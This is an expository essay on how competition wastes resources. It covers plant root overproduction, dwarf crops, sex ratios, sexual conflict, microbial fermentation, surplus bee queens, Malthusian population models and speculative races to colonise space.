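Distance between plants may explain some of the conflicting results. In *The exploitative segregation of plant roots*, Cabal, Martínez-García and colleagues (2020) added to their model the resources a plant uses to carry nutrients back to its stem. The model predicts that very close neighbours will overproduce roots, while plants further apart will grow less root than they would alone. They tested this on pepper plants in a greenhouse, dyeing the roots to tell neighbours apart. According to Princeton University's *How plants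 compete for underground real estate affects climate change* (2020), peppers with a neighbour grew more root near their own stems and less towards the other plant. Their total root mass and seed number did not differ from those of solitary plants.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Murphy and Dudley found that soybeans with root neighbours grew more without reducing the share of growth that went to reproduction. In *Early Root Overproduction Not Triggered by Nutrients Decisive for Competitive Success Belowground*, Padilla, Mommer and colleagues (2013) grew ribwort plantain with red fescue, a grass, for two seasons. The plantain produced 252 per cent more root than expected from its pure stands, and it started before the nutrients ran low. That is strong evidence of a response to a rival, but the experiment had only three or four containers of each kind and did not measure seed loss.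 The 23 per cent loss in soybeans is therefore best treated as a result for one crop in one arrangement.

### Crops that compete less

Natural selection favours plants that beat their neighbours, but farmers want the most grain from the whole field, so they have a reason to favour less competitive plants. *Biomass Allocation Responses to Root Interactions in Wheat Cultivars* calls height the most widely recognised "selfish" attribute of crops. Breeders introduced dwarfing genes into wheat and rice during the Green Revolution of the 1960s and 1970s, and yields rose sharply.

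Part of the gain came from a rise in the harvest index, the share of a crop's above-ground mass that is grain. A 1980 study by Roger Austin and colleagues compared British winter wheats from different decades of the twentieth century. Old and new varieties produced similar amounts of straw and grain combined, but grain made up about 35 per cent of the total in the oldest and about 50 per cent in the newest. For the same total mass, the newest varieties therefore produce 43 per cent more grain than the oldest, or equivalently, the oldest produce 30 per cent less than the newest.

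Experiments with rice in the 1960s showed why natural selection had not produced this improvement. Peter Jennings and colleagues grew short, high-yielding varieties in mixtures with tall, leafy ones that yielded less when grown alone. Within a few seasons, the tall varieties had almost crowded out the short ones.

Dwarf crops had other advantages, so not all of the rise in yield came from reduced competition. Short stems are less likely to fall over when heavy fertiliser makes the ears large. Farmers also used herbicides to kill weeds that a taller crop would have shaded, so the crop lost less by being short.

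Montazeaud, Roumet and colleagues (2025), in *Mixing varieties mitigates early root competition in wheat*, suggest that breeders could reduce competition between roots, as they did between stems. They grew 36 varieties of durum wheat separately and in 54 two-variety mixtures, using 540 transparent containers with six plants in each. When water and nutrients were scarce, the mixtures grew less than expected from the growth of each variety alone. They interpret this as reduced competition, because varieties with large root systems grew less when their neighbours were weaker competitors. But they harvested the seedlings after about three weeks, so they could not tell whether growing less early on would have led to more grain.

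Plants may also compete less with relatives. *A Meta-Analysis of Response Strategies and Interfering Factors of Kin Recognition*, which covers 104 studies, found that plants grew less root and produced more seed beside relatives than beside strangers, although spacing and nutrients affected the results.

### The cost of males

Suppose females of some species lay 20 eggs each and males contribute only sperm. A population of 50 females and 50 males would produce 1,000 eggs, while one of 90 females and 10 males would produce 1,800.

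Competition between parents prevents this. With only ten males, the average male would father 180 offspring, nine times as many as the average female could have. A mother who had sons would therefore have far more grandchildren, and the tendency to have sons would spread until the sexes were about equally common. Ronald Fisher made this argument famous in 1930.

John Maynard Smith later described a related "twofold cost" of males. If a female produced only daughters, without mating, and they survived as well as other young, her descendants would multiply twice as fast as those of a female with equal numbers of sons and daughters. Most animals and plants nevertheless reproduce sexually, probably because mixing genes helps them adapt and get rid of harmful mutations. But a population could mix genes with far fewer males, so even if the benefits of sex outweigh the slower growth, the number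 of males still reflects a contest over who fathers the next generation.

William Hamilton showed in 1967 that this contest weakens when brothers compete mainly with one another. If the offspring of n unrelated mothers mate only among themselves, the simplest version of his theory predicts that the share of sons will be

(n − 1)/(2n)

Sons make up 45 per cent of the young with ten mothers and 25 per cent with two. These happen to be the same shares that rivals spend in a Tullock contest at r = 0.5. A lone mother needs only enough sons to fertilise her daughters. Many parasitic wasps and fig wasps, whose young mate where they hatch, do produce mostly daughters.

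This formula makes the waste unusually easy to calculate, but it applies only to species whose males mate but don't help raise the young. Where fathers feed or guard their young, replacing most males with females would reduce the number of young that survive.

### Flies, beetles and sexual conflict

Males can also reduce the number of offspring produced by harming the females they compete for. Male fruit flies court persistently, and their seminal fluid makes females lay more eggs soon after mating but shortens their lives. A male loses little if his mate dies young after laying the eggs he fertilized, since another male might have fathered her later ones.

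Brett Holland and William Rice removed this conflict in an experiment published in 1999. They gave each female in one set of populations a single, randomly chosen male, and each female in the control populations three males. Under monogamy a male could have no more offspring than his mate, so anything that harmed her reproduction also harmed his. After 47 generations, males from the monogamous populations had become less harmful and females less resistant to harm. The monogamous populations also produced more offspring than the controls.

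The main objection is that competition between males may help a population in the long run. A male that carries many harmful mutations is likely to lose contests for mates, so fewer of those mutations pass to the next generation. Alyson Lumley and colleagues tested this in 2015 with flour beetles that had evolved for six to seven years under strong or weak competition for mates. The researchers then mated brothers with sisters in each generation, which exposes hidden mutations. Families whose ancestors had faced little or no competition had all died out by the tenth generation, while some from the competitive populations were still alive after 20.

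In 2019, Justin Cally and colleagues combined 65 experiments of this general kind. They concluded that the benefits of sexual selection usually outweigh the harm to the population, especially in stressful conditions. But the benefits were weaker for direct measures of population fitness, such as extinction and the proportion of viable offspring, than for traits less closely linked to fitness.

The fly and beetle results are compatible because monogamy ends the harm to females at once, while mutations take many generations to build up and matter more in difficult conditions. In the loss identity, the removal of mutations is a by-product, b, and the harm to females is part of the cost. The balance between the two also depends on how many males there are. Rankin and colleagues cite a lizard population that declined because of harassment by males.

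Competition between males also uses up resources on weapons such as antlers. *Exaggerated evolution of male armaments via male–male competition* (Areja‐Gavina, Torres and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation in which weapons grew over the generations even though fights injured both sides. Males in the model retreated from rivals with much larger weapons, as many real animals do. Retreating avoids some of the losses from fighting, but the males still use just as many resources to grow their weapons.

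### Fast microbes and frugal ones

A microbe can break down sugar quickly or thoroughly. Cells store usable energy in a molecule called ATP. Fermentation yields 2 ATP per molecule of glucose. Respiration uses oxygen to break glucose down completely and yields about 30 in many organisms, but fermentation is usually faster. Thomas Pfeiffer, Stefan Schuster and Sebastian Bonhoeffer argued in a 2001 paper that this creates a conflict between the individual and the group. A cell that competes with others for the same sugar gains by using it quickly, because other cells will consume whatever it leaves.

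Suppose a frugal strain makes ten new cells from each unit of sugar. A greedy strain makes four, but each of its cells takes up sugar five times as fast, so it multiplies twice as fast. If both live in a flask with 100 units of sugar and the experimenter repeatedly moves a sample to a fresh flask, the greedy strain will take over, and the final number of cells in each flask will fall from nearly 1,000 towards 400. If each cell instead starts in its own droplet with one unit of sugar, a frugal cell leaves ten descendants and a greedy one leaves four, so the frugal strain wins if the cells have time to use up the sugar.

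Herwig Bachmann and colleagues carried out this kind of selection in 2013 with *Lactococcus lactis*, a bacterium used to make cheese. They suspended tiny drops of water in oil, with at most about one founding cell in each drop, and repeatedly let the cells grow, pooled them and divided them again. Strains that produced more cells from the same food took over, although they grew more slowly than their ancestors. Faster strains had the advantage in ordinary shared liquid.

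The efficient bacteria had moved from a form of fermentation that yields 2 ATP per glucose to one that yields 3, not to respiration, so their energy gain was at most 50 per cent. The gap between 2 ATP from fermentation and 30 from respiration is a poor estimate of the usual waste for other reasons too. Yeast turns sugar into alcohol, which poisons some of its competitors, and can later respire the alcohol to recover much of the energy, so the yeast's output should include that recovered energy.

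Fast growth on plentiful food may also benefit microbes that have no rivals. Markus Basan and colleagues showed in 2015 that *E. coli* needs less protein to make ATP by fermentation than by respiration, which leaves more protein for growth. Speed and efficiency also don't always conflict. Maja Novak and colleagues compared *E. coli* populations that had evolved for 20,000 generations and found no trade-off between growth rate and yield across populations, although they did find one among cells from the same population. The droplet experiment is convincing evidence that shared food can favour waste, but it does not show how much of the fermentation in nature is wasteful.

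### Too many queens

*Melipona* bees, a group of stingless bees from tropical America, raise queens and workers in identical sealed cells with similar amounts of food. A larva can therefore become a queen without the workers' help. As many as a fifth of the females become queens, although a colony has one queen and only occasionally needs another. The workers kill most of the extra queens soon after they emerge, and the colony loses the work those females would have done.

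Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks described this as a tragedy of the commons in 2004. A larva that becomes a queen has a small chance of having very many offspring, and if she fails, most of the harm falls on the rest of the colony. Most larvae still become workers because that harm also falls on their close relatives. Rankin and colleagues therefore class the surplus of queens as a component tragedy.

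This explanation assumes that larvae control their own development. Warwick Kerr had proposed decades earlier that genes determine which larvae can become queens, and that at most a quarter can. In 2010 Stefan Jarau and colleagues reported that geraniol, a substance from the glands of nurse bees, increases the number of queens. If workers influence the outcome, the surplus queens may be useful to them, for example as ready replacements when the old queen dies.

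Honeybees avoid the problem because their workers control what the larvae eat. A larva becomes a queen only if workers raise it in a large cell and feed it a special diet, and they do this for far fewer than 1 per cent of females.

Honeybee workers also prevent one another from reproducing. A worker cannot mate, but she can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males. Other workers usually eat these eggs, and only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. The queen mates with many males, so most workers are half-sisters. If she mates with ten, a worker shares on average 25 per cent of her genes with the queen's sons but only 15 per cent with another worker's sons. A worker therefore gains by removing other workers' eggs.

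In 2006 Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared ten species of bees and wasps. Fewer workers laid eggs in the species where nestmates destroyed those eggs more effectively. This policing wastes little, because it discourages most workers from laying and the nestmates can eat the eggs they destroy.

When policing fails, a whole colony can die. Workers of the Cape honeybee, a southern African subspecies, can stop helping and reproduce for themselves. Rankin and colleagues cite this as an example of a collapsing tragedy, because a colony with too few workers cannot survive.

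### What limits rivalry

Relatedness limits competition most completely inside a body. Nearly all of an animal's cells descend from one fertilised egg and carry the same genes, so a liver cell gains nothing genetically by competing with the cells that make sperm or eggs. The exception is cancer, where mutated cells multiply at the body's expense. Relatives that live together do not always hold back, because the benefit of restraint can disappear if they compete mainly with one another for food or space.

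Policing can work between individuals that are less closely related, but individuals can then gain by leaving the policing to others. Rankin and colleagues note that policing evolves more easily when punishing does the punisher little harm, as with egg-eating, or when the punisher gets more cooperation in return. Within a genome, genes can suppress another gene that would otherwise get into more than its fair share of sperm or eggs.

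Private access to resources reduces waste even when competitors are unrelated and don't punish each other. A bacterium in its own droplet benefits from the sugar it saves, just as a crew with a fishing quota benefits from the fish it leaves until later. Similarly, plants that have some light to themselves stop competing for height before the competition uses up all their resources. But an organism may have to fight for its private supply, so waste from defending a territory can replace waste from sharing one.

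### Why there is no total for life as a whole

Nobody has estimated the share of all living things' output that competition destroys. The measured losses cannot be added together because they are in different units, such as seeds per soybean plant and cells per gram of sugar. Even within a single plant, the losses from stems and roots overlap, because the plant cannot put the same growth into both.

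The cases are also far from a random sample. Biologists choose species in which they expect a conflict and can measure it, and many of these are crops or laboratory animals. The worst failures are hard to observe because they end in extinction, and the species alive today either avoided such collapses or have not yet suffered one. In the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, cells cooperate to build structures that release spores. Rankin and colleagues describe how cheating strains, which make more spores without helping to build, spread through the population and then drive it extinct.

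The baseline is even harder to define for life as a whole than for a soybean plant, which is still a soybean plant without a root competitor. Without past competition, there might be no trees, and perhaps none of the animals that live in them. Rankin and colleagues regard even a simpler quantity, how often such tragedies arise with or without something to stop them, as perhaps the most challenging open question.

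## Population growth and the Malthusian trap

Extra food in a crowded pond usually leads to more fish rather than better-fed ones. Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, argued in 1798 that something similar happens to people. When incomes rise, more children survive, and the larger population shares the same land, which pushes incomes back down to where they began. Economists call this pattern Malthusian dynamics, and a society that cannot escape it is in a Malthusian trap.

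Like boat owners in an open fishery, parents consider what they themselves gain or lose and ignore how one more person affects everyone else's share.

### The model in two equations

y = A·N^(−α)

population growth = β·ln(y/y*)

In the first equation, y is income per head, N is population, and A covers everything else that affects productivity, such as technology and land quality. The exponent α measures how much crowding lowers income. If α is 0.5, quadrupling the population halves income per head.

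In the second, y* is the income at which births and deaths balance, and β measures how strongly population growth responds to income. If β is 0.01, a population whose income is twice y* grows by about 0.7 per cent a year.

Suppose 100 people have an income of 10 each, which is also y*, and an invention doubles A. Income per head jumps to 20, and the population starts to grow. Each 1 per cent of population growth lowers income by α per cent, so the gap between ln y and ln y* closes at the rate αβ. Half of it is gone after

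ln 2/(αβ)

years. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.01, this half-life is 0.693/0.005, or about 139 years. Income is then about 14, and after another 139 years it is about 12. In the end, 400 people have 10 each. A population that could multiply faster, such as AI workers that companies could copy at will, would use up the gain sooner.

Each newcomer adds to total output. At α = 0.5, a newcomer with an income of 10 adds 5, and the other 5 comes out of everyone else's income.

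If productivity keeps growing, income in the model stays above y* instead of returning to it. At a constant growth rate g, income settles where ln(y/y*) = g/(αβ). With the same α and β, productivity growth of 0.1 per cent a year keeps income 22 per cent above y*, and growth of 0.3 per cent keeps it 82 per cent above.

In *A Brief Note on the Near-Absence of Pre-1500 "Economic Growth"*, DeLong argues that parents in poor patriarchal societies used extra income to raise more children because reaching late middle age without a surviving son came close to social death. When a population grows slowly, about a third of people end up in that position, so the pressure on families with resources to spare was great.

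### Better land, potatoes and maize

If the model is right, countries with better land or technology should in the long run have had more people, but not richer ones. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested this by comparing countries in 1500. They measured the quality of each country's land from its soil, its temperature and the share that farmers could cultivate. They used the time since each country's inhabitants took up farming as a proxy for technology, because societies that farmed early had a head start in writing, transport and industry. They also controlled for latitude, continent and access to water.

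| In the 31 countries with income data | Change in population density | Change in income per head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent better land | +0.58% | +0.04% |
| 1 per cent longer history of farming | +1.34% | +0.16% |

Neither effect on income is statistically significant, and the results for density are similar in a larger sample of 147 countries. The land estimate is fairly precise, since its margin of error rules out an income effect much above 0.1 per cent. The farming estimate is less precise and is also compatible with an effect of 0.4 per cent.

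The income figures, which the economic historian Angus Maddison compiled, are a larger worry. In *If Not Malthusian, Then Why?*, Wu (2015) suspects that some of them are guesses based on the Malthusian view that Ashraf and Galor were testing. Maddison denied this. When Ashraf and Galor reweighted the countries to allow for poor data, the income effects for 1500 remained insignificant.

New crops provide a different test because historians know roughly when they arrived. In eighteenth-century England, an acre of potatoes yielded about three times as much food energy as an acre of wheat, barley or oats. *The Potato's Contribution to Population and Urbanization* (Nunn and Qian, 2011) compared Old World countries with different amounts of land suited to potatoes, before and after farmers began to grow them widely around 1700. It concluded that the potato accounted for about a quarter of Old World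 population growth between 1700 and 1900.

Much of the best potato land is in Europe, where the population was growing quickly for other reasons. Villalobos and Sevilla (2023), in *Potatoes*, repeated the analysis and found that the potato's estimated share of the growth fell to a sixth when they compared countries only with others on the same continent. By their figures, the population in 1900 was 2.47 times its 1700 level. Without potatoes, it would have been 1.95 times on the original estimate, or about 2.1 times on the lower one.

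Potatoes also seem to have made people better off for a while. Nunn and Qian found that French soldiers from villages with ideal potato land were about half an inch taller after the crop arrived. They also attribute 27 to 34 per cent of the rise in urbanisation to potatoes, and treat urbanisation as a sign of higher incomes. Ashraf and Galor object to this because a densely populated country may have more towns without being richer. The soldiers' heights are better evidence, since they reflect what people ate as children.

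In China the new crop was maize. Chen and Kung (2015), in *Of Maize and Men*, followed 267 prefectures from 1600 to 1910 and dated the arrival of maize by its first mention in local gazetteers, the official district records. Growing maize raised a prefecture's population density by about 10 per cent but had no clear effect on wages or urbanisation.

Chen and Kung's figures imply that maize increased China's population by about 4.6 per cent between 1776 and 1910, not by the nearly 19 per cent they state. The share of prefectures growing maize rose from 52 to 98.5 per cent, and their calculation adds 10 per cent to the population of each prefecture that adopted it. The population grew by 24.6 per cent, so maize accounts for about 19 per cent of the growth. The effect on wages may have been too small to detect, because if α was 0.5 and the population had fully adjusted, a 10 per cent rise in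 density corresponds to an initial income gain of only about 5 per cent.

*Maize and Precolonial Africa* (2018) reports that maize raised population density in Africa as well, with little sign of economic growth, and increased the number of people whom traders sold into the Atlantic slave trade.

### How quickly English incomes fell back

*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) uses England's unusually long records of wages and population to estimate both parts of the model from 1250 to 1870. The Black Death of 1348 and later plagues roughly halved the population by 1450, and wages rose substantially. As the population recovered, wages fell again. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300.

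Bouscasse and colleagues estimate from the change in wages between the 1340s and the 1360s that a 1 per cent fall in population raised wages by about 0.7 per cent. Crowding therefore lowered wages a great deal, but the population responded weakly to income. In their main estimate β is 0.003 a year, so a doubling of income raised population growth by about 0.2 percentage points a year, and a gain in income took 354 years to shrink by half.

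That estimate assumes that people always worked the same number of days. One set of records suggests that they worked fewer days when wages were high, so their yearly income rose less than their daily wage. Allowing for this raises β to 0.009 and cuts the half-life to 116 years. Earlier researchers estimated 107 and 431 years.

The margin of error on the main estimate includes zero, so the English population may not have responded to income at all. The estimate that allows workdays to vary excludes zero, but historians disagree about how much working time changed. The data show the effect of population on wages much more clearly than the reverse effect.

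Slow adjustment helps reconcile the other tests. By 1500, most countries had been farming for thousands of years, long enough for the original gains in income to disappear. By 1900, potatoes had been widespread for two centuries at most. After 200 years, 30 per cent of a gain remains if the half-life is 116 years, and about two-thirds remains if it is 354 years.

Population growth could still hold wages down for generations. English wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 even though productivity was rising, which Bouscasse and colleagues attribute to rapid growth in the number of workers.

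### Why incomes could stay above subsistence

The income y* can be well above what a person needs to survive, although people often call it subsistence. Anything that raises deaths or lowers births at a given income also raises y*. If war and disease add half a percentage point to the yearly death rate at every income level, then with α = 0.5 and β = 0.01, income per head settles 65 per cent higher and the population settles 63 per cent lower.

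Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth argued in 2013 that Europe grew richer after the Black Death because death rates stayed high, which kept wages high for centuries. Survivors earned more and spent some of the extra money on goods made in towns, so the towns grew. Towns were unhealthy, merchants carried diseases between them, and rulers taxed the new wealth to pay for wars in which armies spread disease further. Gregory Clark similarly argues, according to an eCampusOntario textbook, that poor hygiene was a major reason for Europe's higher standard of living.

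Chen and Kung found that in China an additional war lowered population density by about 2.3 per cent, and an additional epidemic by 4 per cent. This supports one step of the argument but does not show that the survivors became richer. A war that destroys farms and workshops could easily leave them poorer.

Productivity growth is another possible explanation. Wu cites revised estimates in which output per head doubled in England between 1270 and 1700 and almost tripled in the Netherlands between 1000 and 1500. Bouscasse and colleagues show that such golden ages can occur in a Malthusian economy when the population responds slowly. In their model, productivity growth of 3 per cent a decade eventually doubles wages. But they find no productivity growth in England before 1600, so it cannot explain the high wages there after the plagues.

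A more basic objection is that some things people enjoy do not help them raise more children. *Entertaining Malthus* (Dutta, Levine and colleagues, 2018) adds a second good to the Malthusian model, one that improves people's lives without affecting population growth. Food per person may then stay at subsistence level while consumption of everything else rises without limit.

Suppose a population is stable when each person has 10 loaves of bread. People spend half their working time baking and half putting on shows, which at first gives each person 10 loaves and 10 shows. If an invention doubles the number of shows that an hour of work produces, everyone sees 20 shows. Each person still has 10 loaves, so the population does not grow and the gain is permanent.

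If the invention doubles the output of bread instead, the population grows until each person is back to 10 loaves. By then, crowding has halved what an hour of any work produces, so each person sees only 5 shows and is worse off than before the invention. Wu uses this result to explain why early farmers had harder lives than the hunter-gatherers before them. The result assumes that crowding reduces both kinds of output equally, although actors need less land than farmers do.

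If luxuries had improved even slightly faster than farming, living standards would have risen steadily. Wu accepts that they did not before modern times, and attributes this to competition between groups. People tend to move from places with plenty of food and few luxuries to places with more luxuries, and they take their farming methods with them. In Wu's simulations, even a slight bias in migration cancels a strong tendency to grow. The simulations show that the mechanism could work, but not how much it mattered in history.

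### Whether a larger population is a loss

In the worked example, the invention raised total output from 1,000 to 2,000 at once, and to 4,000 after the population had grown. The newcomers consumed the gain by living on it, whereas lobbyists competing for a licence use up resources in a fight over a fixed prize. Whether population growth destroyed value in this example depends on how one counts the newcomers' lives.

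Population growth cancelled the whole gain in average welfare, because average income rose from 10 to 20 and then fell back to 10. How much of the gain in total welfare it cancelled depends on the income at which a life is just worth living. Suppose each person's welfare equals their income minus that level.

| Income at which life is just worth living | Total welfare before the invention (100 people with 10) | After it, with no population growth (100 people with 20) | After population growth (400 people with 10) |
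|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 600 | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| 8 | 200 | 1,200 | 800 |
| 12 | −200 | 800 | −800 |

If life is worth living at any income above 4, population growth makes total welfare 50% higher than it would have been with a stable population. If the threshold is 8, growth makes total welfare a third lower than with a stable population, though still four times what it was before the invention. If the threshold is 12, people at y* have lives that are worse than nothing, and population growth increases the number of such people.

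Growth breaks even when the level is about 6.7. An extra unit of income probably matters less to someone who already has 20, which makes a larger population look better. If welfare increases with the logarithm of income, the break-even level rises to about 7.9.

The demographic evidence cannot show whether life is good or terrible at y*, the income that keeps a population stable. A population can be stable because each woman has two children who both grow up, or because each has six and four die young. Income per head could be the same in both cases. The calculation also leaves out the transition, when several generations live on more than 10.

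Both ways of counting have consequences that many people reject. Derek Parfit pointed out in 1984 that on the total view, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. On the average view, it is bad to add a happy person who is slightly less happy than everyone else, even if nobody is worse off. Average incomes in England rose after the Black Death, so anyone who judges a society by its average income must also count the plague as an improvement.

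Some philosophers take a third view, that nobody loses by never being born. On that view, the 300 extra lives do nothing to offset the lower incomes of those who would have lived anyway. Deaths from hunger and disease still count as losses, so a society that limits its numbers through late marriage does better than one that limits them through famine.

### The fall in fertility and its possible reversal

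Both parts of the model have changed since Malthus wrote. Coal replaced much of the energy from firewood, animals and human muscle, all of which needed land. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that land's weight in English production fell from 0.54 to 0.29 between 1760 and 1860. As land's weight fell, the half-life of a gain in their main model rose to 556 years.

The link between income and births reversed in the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest this happened because education became more valuable, which led parents to spend more on each child instead of having more children, and because women gained more influence within marriage. In the model, β becomes negative, so higher income slows population growth. Rivalry may even hold births down, as it appears to do among South Korean parents who compete by paying for tutoring.

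This change is part of the demographic transition. Death rates fall first, so the population grows rapidly, and birth rates fall later. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, a post on the history blog ACOUP, argues that Malthus saw the first phase in Britain and mistook it for a general rule. According to the post, forecasters expect the world's population to peak at around 10.5 billion later this century, and farmers can already grow enough food for that many people.

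Low fertility may not last, because some groups still have large families. The Amish, a traditional Christian community in North America, have grown from about 5,000 people in 1900 to about 400,000 today. If children inherit a tendency to have large families, through genes or upbringing, such groups will make up a growing share of the population. Jason Collins and Lionel Page argued in 2019 that world population is therefore unlikely to stop growing permanently.

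Suppose 1 per cent of a population belongs to a group that grows by 2 per cent a year, while everyone else declines by 1 per cent a year. The total falls for about 130 years, to 40 per cent of its starting level, and then begins to rise. After about 153 years, the fast-growing group is in the majority.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that children will behave like their parents. French-speaking Catholics in Quebec had large families for generations, but the province's fertility rate fell from about four children per woman in the late 1950s to about two by 1970. People also leave high-fertility groups. With 30 years between generations, a group that would otherwise grow by 2 per cent a year stops growing if about 45 per cent of each generation leaves.

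Even lasting population growth would not by itself bring back the trap. Income per head grows at the rate of productivity growth minus α times the rate of population growth. If α is 0.3 and the population grows by 2 per cent a year, productivity growth of 0.6 per cent a year would keep income per head from falling. That is slow by modern standards, but it would have to continue as long as the population grew. At 2 per cent a year, a population grows sevenfold every century.

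## Whether long-run competition destroys what people value

If the human population kept growing by 2 per cent a year, in about 1,300 years there would be as many people for every star in the Milky Way as there are on Earth today. No ship could cross the galaxy that quickly, so people would have to compete for the places they could reach. Writers on the distant future fear that such competition would destroy most of what people value, but they often fail to distinguish two fears that need different remedies.

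Suppose two civilisations settle 100 galaxies between them. One wants to fill them with happy people and the other with works of art. Each gets 50 galaxies but burns 30 of them as fuel in the race to reach the rest. That leaves 40 of the 100, and both civilisations would gain by agreeing to travel more slowly.

Now suppose one civilisation wants happy lives and the other only wants to grow. Nobody burns anything, but the second civilisation expands faster and gets 95 galaxies. An agreement can't help both sides, because the growing civilisation already has what it wants. The dissipation ratio, d, is zero, and the loss identity gives a loss of zero because it doesn't count transfers as losses. But 45 fewer galaxies hold happy lives than under an even split, which is a loss to anyone who values those lives.

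### Hanson's race to the stars

The fear of a wasteful race has a detailed economic model behind it. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, imagines settlers who send out "seeds", craft that each land at a star, build a colony there and launch more seeds. The argument has four main premises:

- Colonies differ in what they want, or their values can change, and each colony makes its own decisions.
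- Nobody enforces property rights in empty star systems, so each system goes to whoever lands first. Hanson thinks such rights would be hard to enforce against craft that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light.
- Technology has stopped improving.
- Settlement continues for so many generations that the fastest settlers pull ahead of everyone else.

A colony that keeps some of its resources to build a pleasant society launches fewer or slower seeds for new colonies, so other settlers overtake its descendants. Eventually the only settlers left at the frontier are those who care mainly about staying there.

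The model also shows how many resources they would use. If a colony has resources R, each seed requires C, and A seeds must set out for one to survive, the colony has on average R/(CA) successors. If that number were above 1, some colonies could launch seeds sooner or send them further and still replace themselves, so they would pull ahead. The number is therefore 1 at a stable frontier. A colony with enough resources for 1,000 seeds launches them so early, or sends them so far, that on average 999 fail.

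Settlers would also pay far more for tougher seeds. If the danger per light-year is constant, halving it reduces the number of seeds needed to its square root. A colony that had to launch a trillion ordinary seeds for one to survive would need only a million seeds that faced half the danger, so it would pay up to a million times as much for each.

Even so, the settlers don't use everything. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Collecting most of a star's light might take too long for settlers in a hurry, so most starlight would go unused. Slower settlers with other values could arrive later and use it. Hanson considers their absence perhaps the model's most serious omission, and says it also leaves out property rights and coordination between colonies. In a later version, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson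 2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

The timing of an agreement matters because Hanson's race can change from one kind of problem into the other. The first settlers may dislike burning stars and gladly sign a treaty. After many generations of selection, the settlers at the frontier would value speed more than anything a treaty could save.

### How much speed the fuel buys

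The speed of light limits what settlers can gain by burning more fuel. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, considers a civilisation that can turn mass into energy with perfect efficiency. If it makes a fraction f of its material into probes and uses the rest as fuel, their speed is

v = c√(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light. The table applies this to a journey of a billion light-years, ignoring the fuel for braking and the expansion of the universe.

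| Fuel per kilogram of probe | Speed, as a share of light speed | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 86.6% | 1,155 million years |
| 9 kg | 99.5% | 1,005 million years |
| 99 kg | 99.995% | 1,000.05 million years |

The first 8 extra kilograms save 150 million years, and the next 90 save only 5 million. Collisions with gas and dust also limit speed in practice. Sandberg calculates that the gas between the stars would heat a one-metre cube to the melting point of iron at about 99.7 per cent of light speed, although a long, thin probe could go faster.

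Launching the probes need not take much energy either. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, designed a project to send probes directly to every galaxy within reach. The civilisation would first dismantle Mercury to build a swarm of mirrors around the sun that would capture a third of its output. Each probe would carry an engine for slowing down and a 30-gram machine that could copy itself on arrival.

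| Engine | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

Nobody knows how to build a self-copying machine that weighs 30 grams. But even with a 500-tonne machine, the most demanding launch would use 11,400 years of the swarm's output, about two-millionths of the sun's remaining lifetime.

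Long flights also weaken Hanson's argument. Suppose seeds travel at 90 per cent of light speed, and each colony needs 100 years to launch more. With stops 10 light-years apart, the frontier advances at 9 per cent of light speed, and colonies that burned their stars to halve the delay would raise that to 16 per cent. With stops 100,000 light-years apart, halving the delay raises the frontier's speed by less than 0.05 per cent. Armstrong and Sandberg think that two or three generations of probes could reach nearly every star, which would leave selection little time to work.

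*Relativistic Colonization*, an online forum post, argues that settlers could spread by a method that is more efficient and plausible than launching directly from one solar system, and closer to Hanson's picture.

A small gain in speed can still decide who wins. A probe that arrives a year late may find every star taken, just as a trader who is a few millionths of a second late gets nothing. Sandberg finds that if two groups start from the same place at the same time and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources can win every target by matching whatever its rival does and using the surplus to go faster. The weaker group has little reason to commit any resources unless it can launch in secret.

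Using up all resources at the start is also a poor way to win. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with most of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. A poorer group would need 361 years to get there directly, but it can arrive after 214 years if it first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch.

Sandberg concludes that settling space need not waste a significant share of its resources, but allows for two main exceptions. First, once rival settlers have reached the highest practical speed, they may keep launching more probes because each is another chance to win, and this could use up any amount of material. Second, settlers may lose contact before they have agreed on good rules, and may then use resources too early. The same energy might do far more useful work later, when the universe is colder.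 By one calculation that Sandberg cites, using resources too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰.

The case that competition must waste resources on a vast scale is therefore weak, provided that long flights are possible and somebody sets the rules early. The physics does not show that people with good values would win.

### Fun as a competitive handicap

In a 2004 paper, *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom explored how evolution could remove what people value. In one scenario, minds that run on computers hand over more and more of their thinking to standard modules, because the modules do each task better. The economy keeps growing, but perhaps nobody is left who experiences anything.

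In the other scenario, minds remain conscious but stop having fun. Bostrom suggests that humour, music and dancing may have evolved partly as ways to show off health and intelligence. If a reliable test could show the same qualities with less effort, people who spent their evenings working would outcompete people who spent them dancing. Bostrom's remedy is a single world authority that could tax or restrain those who care only about multiplying.

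Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch" is the best-known popular account, and it includes both kinds of loss. In one example, 1,000 fish farms share a lake. Each farm earns $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm, including itself, $1 a month. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every farm runs a filter, each earns $700. An owner who switches theirs off earns $999 and lowers every other farm's income to $699. If all the owners do the same, they earn nothing, so they would all vote for compulsory filters.

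Alexander also describes rats on a crowded island. Some make art, while others spend all their time finding food and have more young. Eventually no artists are left. Here a rule that protected art would hold back the rats that multiply fastest, so those rats have no reason to support it. Alexander hopes that a superintelligent AI that shares human values will keep competition in check.

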